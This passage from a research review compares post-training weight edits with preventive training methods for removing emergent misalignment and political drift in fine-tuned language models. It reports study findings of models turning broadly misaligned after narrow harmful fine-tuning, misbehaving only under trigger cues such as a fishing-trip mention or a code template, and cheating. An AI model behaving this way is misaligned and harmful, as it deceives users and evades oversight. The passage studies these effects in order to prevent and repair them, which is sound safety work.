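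The edit did so little because it hardly changed what the models had learned. The persona component made up only about 0.3% of the weight change. Nadaf's subspace for this edit had twelve of 5,120 dimensions, and twelve random directions would capture about 0.2% of an update's squared length.

### The dose test

Nadaf's last edit removed the persona subspace from six matrices of the original model, two in each of three layers. To test whether this had removed the persona or only suppressed it, Nadaf injected the persona direction into the activations at increasing doses and recorded how the broad margin changed.

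The onset is the smallest dose that raises the margin by at least 4 nats above the same model's score with no injection, and the slope is the rise in the margin per unit of dose. If the edit had removed the persona, the onset should be higher and the slope shallower than before the edit. Both should stay about the same if the persona was only suppressed.

| Model | Injected direction | Onset dose | Slope |
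|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, estimated again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | not reached | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose and responded more strongly, with a slope 1.21 times the original's (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.37). Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model to check whether the persona had moved to a new direction. About 97% of the newly extracted persona lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. The deleted weights were still gone, but the edit had changed only three of the model's 48 layers, and other layers still wrote to the same part of the residual stream.

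The test is convincing about this edit, but it is demanding. The injection adds the persona directly to the activations, so it bypasses the matrices that Nadaf edited. An edit that stopped the model from producing the persona by itself could still fail the test if later layers responded to the injection as usual.

### How far the failures generalise

Only one of the three edits changed a model that had learned something harmful. The other two, including the one in the dose test, changed the original Qwen model. All the experiments used LoRA on that one model and concerned harmful advice rather than politics.

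Another weakness of the edits is that they all applied directions found in the activations directly to the weights, where those directions had roughly chance overlap with misalignment. Nadaf never removed the write core after training. This omission matters for political repair because an ideology component estimated from several models' task vectors would resemble the write core more than the persona subspace. The failures are therefore evidence mainly against vectors built from activations. Even so, Perin and colleagues suppressed prompted traits by writing an activation direction into the weights, though their edit was large and pushed against the trait.

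The margin is also an imperfect substitute for behaviour. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on harmless data from four fields raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 nats, nearly as much as training on harmful data did (128 nats). Yet a judge rated only 1% of the written answers from the model trained on harmless data as misaligned, compared with 27% from the model trained on harmful data.

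Nadaf concludes that the results favour the inference account, mainly because the persona existed before training and injecting it was enough to cause misalignment. The effect of spreading harmful data over more fields is less clear. With the total amount of data fixed, training on four fields together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding four separately trained adapters did, but the joint model's full margin was 9.2 nats lower. Accumulation may still play a part, because harmless data also had a large effect, similar to the drift that Graham and colleagues found after training on balanced economics answers.

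### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and co-authors compared this narrow solution with broad misalignment. They found the broad solution much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

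This helps explain why ordinary training produces drift, but it does not rule out repairing the drift with a weight edit. If a narrow solution exists, an edit might reach weights that training would not have found. But those weights might be less stable, so that further training moves the model back towards the broad solution.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that the narrow and broad behaviours are linked. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in others. They converted the rates to z-scores, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. When plotted against each other, the converted rates for each pair of fields fell close to a straight line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training length mostly moved models along that line.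 These settings therefore reduced the broad behaviour mainly by weakening the narrow one, as we would expect if a single disposition produced both.

However, the line changed when the researchers trained only part of the model. When they trained it on medical advice and tested it on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. A shallower slope means the broad behaviour increases less as the narrow one grows stronger, so the two are partly separable in this case. For sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), the slope was close to 1 whichever layers they updated. Nobody knows which of these patterns political stances follow.

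Drake and Eberstadt report the clearest exception to the idea of a single disposition. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that the persona is a shortcut for reducing training error, and that a method with enough capacity can reduce the error without it. The exception is limited to subtly harmful data, because full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment. Political answers that state their position openly may be closer to the medical case.

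### Why dilution can work where subtraction failed

Zhou and Rodolà weakened broad misalignment by merging, in experiments that included the same base model and the same kind of public adapters as Nadaf's. The two results are compatible. A merge that gives a harmless adapter a 20% share shrinks every part of the harmful update by a fifth, including whatever carries the disposition, while Nadaf's subtraction removed about 0.3% of the update and probably missed that part. Because merging shrinks the whole update, it works without locating the disposition but also weakens the trained behaviour.

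In those merges the broad behaviour faded faster than the trained one. A single disposition could produce this pattern, so it does not show that the broad behaviour is a separate part of the update. Suppose the z-score of the broad rate is always 0.6 times that of the narrow rate, minus 1. When 90% of the narrow answers are harmful, 41% of the broad ones are. If a merge lowers the narrow rate to 50%, the broad rate falls to 16%. The model then keeps 56% of the narrow behaviour and only 39% of the broad behaviour, even though both depend on one underlying quantity.

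A weight edit meant to remove political drift should leave less drift than a weaker fine-tune with the same target stance. Otherwise, the edit has only weakened the effect of the training.

### Testing a political repair for hidden drift

A political dose test needs a different reference from Nadaf's. A repair only has to return the model's other positions to where they started, and the base model can already write as a conservative when prompted. The test should therefore check whether the repaired model is easier to push to the right than the base model.

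The researcher would first find a left–right direction in the base model by comparing its activations on the same text after a description of a conservative speaker and after one of a liberal speaker. They would then inject this direction at increasing doses into the base, drifted and repaired models and measure their stance scores on off-target issues. Suppose the base model scores −0.5 on policing, the drifted model scores 0, and the base needs a dose of 0.2 to reach 0. If the repaired model starts at −0.5 and also needs 0.2, it responds as the base does. If it needs only 0.1, the edit has restored the score but left the model easier to push than the base.

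Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is a random direction of the same size, which should have little effect. The second is a copy of the drifted model with its whole update scaled down until its target retention matches the repaired model's. This copy shows how much of any extra sensitivity comes from holding the tax stance. Finding the left–right direction again in the repaired model would not mean the edit had failed, because the base model has one too.

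Further training can also expose hidden drift. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour and then trained them again, either on the original harmful data or on unrelated reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning cut cheating by GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3% to 5.9%, but they found that this kind of suppression was often shallow and easy to reverse. The best method varied, and for one smaller model supervised fine-tuning was more durable than their own method.

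In a political version, the repaired model, the scaled-down model and the base would all receive the same extra training. Training on unrelated data would show whether the drift returns by itself. Training on a few right-leaning answers about one non-target issue would show whether it returns after fewer examples than it takes to make the base drift. The researcher should also match answer lengths across training sets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

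Drift can also remain in contexts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could still misbehave when prompts contained coding cues.

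These interventions changed the training data, so they aren't evidence that weight edits leave the same kind of trigger. Nadaf did find that a framing prompt raised the edited model's preference for misaligned answers, although the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the rise reached the onset threshold. For a model trained on tax answers, a suitable test would be to ask it about policing in the textbook style of those answers, or within a question about how a city should spend its tax revenue. The base model should get the same prompts.

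## Repair after training compared with prevention during training

A developer who still has the training data can repeat the fine-tuning with a method that causes less drift. Editing the weights afterwards is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources, leaves less drift at the same target retention, or is possible when retraining is not. Researchers have measured political drift directly for three preventive methods (freezing neurons, mixing in generic data and gradient projection), but nobody seems to have done so for repair by subtraction, projection or merging.

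### Freezing the general political neurons

InhibitFT, a method from Zhang and colleagues, sets the gradients for the output weights and biases of the "general political neurons" to zero while the model trains on one topic. Those parameters stay at their base values, and the rest of the model trains as usual. The table shows the root-mean-square shift of Llama-3.1-8B on the other five topics after right-leaning training.

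| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Residual drift with general neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 51% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 54% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 64% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 71% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 79% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 92% |

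The method halved the drift from training on crime but barely changed the drift from training on science. The mean relative fall over the six topics was about 31%. The paper reports 20.6%, which matches the absolute fall in points. In the other three models, the mean relative fall was 35% to 38%, although the paper again gives about 20% for each.

In the control, freezing random neurons made the drift slightly worse in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed it on average in the other models, so the choice of neurons matters. Training runs also seem to vary a lot. After training on race, freezing random neurons raised the drift by 0.200, almost as much as InhibitFT lowered it on average, and the paper gives no error bars.

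When Zhang and colleagues froze more neurons by selecting the top 25% for each topic instead of the top 5%, the drift from training on crime rose from 0.433 to 0.703, even though the larger frozen set includes the smaller one. They suggest that selecting more neurons separates general from topic-specific ones less precisely. The model may also have learned the stance through other weights that affect many topics.

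The test's main weakness is that the researchers found the neurons by training on all six topics and then measured drift on the same topics, so it doesn't show whether freezing these neurons prevents drift on a topic left out of the search. They report that the stance on the trained topic was unaffected but give no figures, so target retention can't be calculated.

### Mixing in generic data

Graham and colleagues tested a much simpler method. They retrained GPT-4.1 on their 200 economics answers plus 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. They kept the number of passes through the data the same, so the model saw each economics answer as often as before.

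The left-leaning model kept about half its drift (+0.10 instead of +0.20) and still differed significantly from the base in all ten subjects outside economics. The right-leaning model's average drift fell from −0.20 to −0.02, and it still showed a significant shift in only two of the ten subjects, the environment (−0.10) and science and technology (−0.04). Almost none of its drift remained on criminal justice, where it had been largest.

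Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, since right-leaning training works against that lean and may lose more of its effect when diluted. The result resembles their prompting experiment, in which right-leaning economics examples also left the model's other positions almost unchanged. But their breakdown of the mixed models covers only subjects outside economics, so it does not show whether mixing also weakened the economic stance. If mixing weakened that stance as much as it reduced the drift, it did no better than a weaker fine-tune would have.

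Mixing in ordinary data can also hide a broad effect without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answers inside a code template. A model trained on a mix that includes political text could likewise look neutral on policing in a casual chat but drift when the question reads like an economics textbook.

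The choice of generic data matters too. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares preventive methods applied while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows the results averaged over the four datasets.

| Method during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
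|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Steering with an "evil" persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% extra generic data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% extra generic data, chosen by a score | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The score selects answers to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, relative to the aligned model's own error. The researchers discard refusals and add the remaining answers to the training set. With 5% more data, this method nearly eliminated the broad behaviour and kept all of the trained behaviour. The probability penalty also reduced the broad behaviour, but it removed almost half of the trained behaviour. In a political fine-tune, such a penalty on the training examples would also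 work against learning the target stance.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, mixing in the model's reports about itself worked better than mixing in ordinary instruction data.

A political version of the score could compare the base model with models that had drifted after training on other issues. It would favour generic answers to which the drifted models assign low probability. However, Kaczér and colleagues' main evaluation used general questions without cues from the training data, so hidden effects like those Dubiński and colleagues found could remain.

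### Blocking new reliance on a direction

Gradient projection has the most direct comparison between prevention and a repair of the finished model. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP, which trains the model twice. The first run is an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. For each weight matrix, the researchers take the strongest singular direction of the resulting update, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. They then discard the update and train again from the base, changing each gradient g to

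g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

GRASP keeps uᵀWv, which measures how strongly the matrix W connects v to u, close to its value in the base model. Suppose that value is 2 and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 5. Deleting the direction from the weights would set it to 0, while GRASP keeps it near 2. The model keeps its existing use of the direction, but fine-tuning cannot make it rely on the direction more.

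GRASP needs no political labels, but it assumes that the strongest direction carries the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is approximately true if the trait pushes the weights the same way in every example and dominates the update, while the wanted task is spread over many directions. Training on financial advice about mortgages, pensions and insurance may meet these conditions. Training on a single political stance probably does not, because every answer about taxation also pushes the weights towards that stance. The strongest direction could then carry the target stance, or a mixture of the stance and the ideology.

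In the political experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then measured the probability of a right-leaning response to prompts on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. GPT-4o also rated the substance of the model's financial advice from 0 to 5.

| Model | Probability of a right-leaning response | Drift | Financial content |
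|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Direction removed from activations after training | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP left 45% of the drift, compared with 58% for repair after training, and the GRASP model gave better financial advice. But all three fine-tuned models gave much less substantial advice than the base model. GRASP's advantage may come partly from learning less of Reddit's casual style. The experiment also had no target political stance to preserve.

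The after-training repair in this comparison edits activations, not weights. A closer comparison would be to delete the strongest direction from the finished update, which can be done without a second training run. The political comparison does not include this edit, so it doesn't establish whether retraining was necessary. Retraining lets the rest of the update adapt to the constraint, which could help the model learn the task but could also let it learn the unwanted trait in another way.

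Misalignment returned in a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. When the researchers blocked a direction found from labelled activations, 1.0% of the model's answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 9.8% after two. When they blocked GRASP's own directions instead, none of its answers were misaligned after two or three passes, and the model kept about 97% of the gain in writing insecure code.

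### Stopping early or training more gently

Early stopping can prevent a side effect if the model learns the intended task before the side effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by training 12 open models on insecure code and saving checkpoints. Only two models became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more in one run. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than the same model trained on secure code.

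At those checkpoints, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs. This is encouraging, although a checkpoint without a statistically significant effect may still have a small one.

Early stopping was much less effective for reckless medical advice. Broad misalignment appeared when training was about 39% complete on average, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical advice is too close in meaning to the test questions about safety and harm. Political issues are probably also too close to one another, since taxation and policing both involve the role of government.

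The limited political evidence fits this, since halving the number of passes through the economics data only slightly reduced the drift in Graham and colleagues' Gemma models. Early stopping isn't always better than repair, because Huang and colleagues got a better trade-off by merging with the base model than by stopping early.

A lower learning rate is an alternative for closed models whose checkpoints are unavailable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, and nobody appears to have tested the method on political drift.

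### When repair is the better option

The table compares the main options for a developer who wants to train one stance. Extra runs are those beyond the ordinary fine-tune.

| Method | Access needed | Extra training runs | Can the developer undo it without retraining? | Evidence on political data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing political neurons | Weights and training code | 12 to find the neurons, if none exist yet | No | Four models, no unseen topics |
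| Mixing in generic data | Training data; an API is enough | None if planned from the start, but a longer run | No | GPT-4.1, one mixing ratio |
| Gradient projection | Weights, data and training code | 1 | Yes, if the first run's weights are kept | One small model, no target stance |
| Early stopping | Saved checkpoints | None | Yes, by restoring a later checkpoint | Only indirect |
| Merging with the base | Base and fine-tuned weights | None | Yes | None found |
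| Subtracting or projecting out a trained ideology vector | Base and fine-tuned weights, plus data on other issues | 10 | Yes | None found |

Prevention has the better evidence, so it is usually the better first choice for a developer who controls the training. Mixing in generic data is the easiest option to add. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on safety training, notes that defences during fine-tuning generally require changing the training process and may also need extra safety data.

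Repair makes more sense when training is already over. Someone who downloads a drifted model may have the base weights but not the training data, and a company may discover the drift only after a long and expensive run. A weight edit is also easier to adjust, because the developer can change its strength and retest the model within minutes, while changing the data mixing ratio requires another training run.

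### Whether an ideology vector pays for itself

Estimating an ideology vector from ten extra fine-tuning runs makes little sense for a single model if retraining it once would be enough. Merging with the base model and using Perin and colleagues' training-free vector require no extra runs, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

The usual reply is that one vector could serve many fine-tunes of the same base model. IdeoINST covers six topics, so twelve runs (one left and one right per topic) are enough to build a vector for each target topic from the other five. If prevention takes one extra run per model, the two approaches require equal training at twelve models. Graham and colleagues' mixed economics runs used about 2.4 times as many training tokens (words or word fragments) as their ordinary ones. Compared with mixed runs like these, the vectors would require less total training from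 the ninth model on, assuming that ordinary runs are all about the same size and both methods work equally well. Zhang and colleagues' political neurons might also be reusable across models, so this advantage may not be unique to repair.

Training may also be a small part of the total cost. Graham and colleagues used about 3.2 million tokens to train 22 versions of GPT-4.1 and about 199 million to evaluate their models. At that scale, ten more short fine-tunes would cost little compared with carefully checking the repaired model on many issues. The objection would be stronger with larger training sets.

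Whether one vector works for many models is less certain. The best precedent comes from safety training, where Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, added a safety vector to models fine-tuned for several languages, coding and mathematics. The vector reduced harmfulness from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapter-type methods and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, and the models kept most of their task performance. *EnchTable* (2025) also builds a safety vector once and reuses it across tasks, but adjusts the scaling when merging it into each model to limit interference.

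Other results show the limits of using one repair for every model. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that Bhardwaj and colleagues' method severely reduced performance on three fine-tuning tasks, including one that involves writing shell commands. The paper attributes the loss to changing too many weights. *HyperRepair* (2026), which restores general abilities lost in fine-tuning, found that repairs tailored to each model worked better than a shared one. Projection tailors the amount it removes to each model, but it still assumes the ideology lies in the same direction in every fine-tune.
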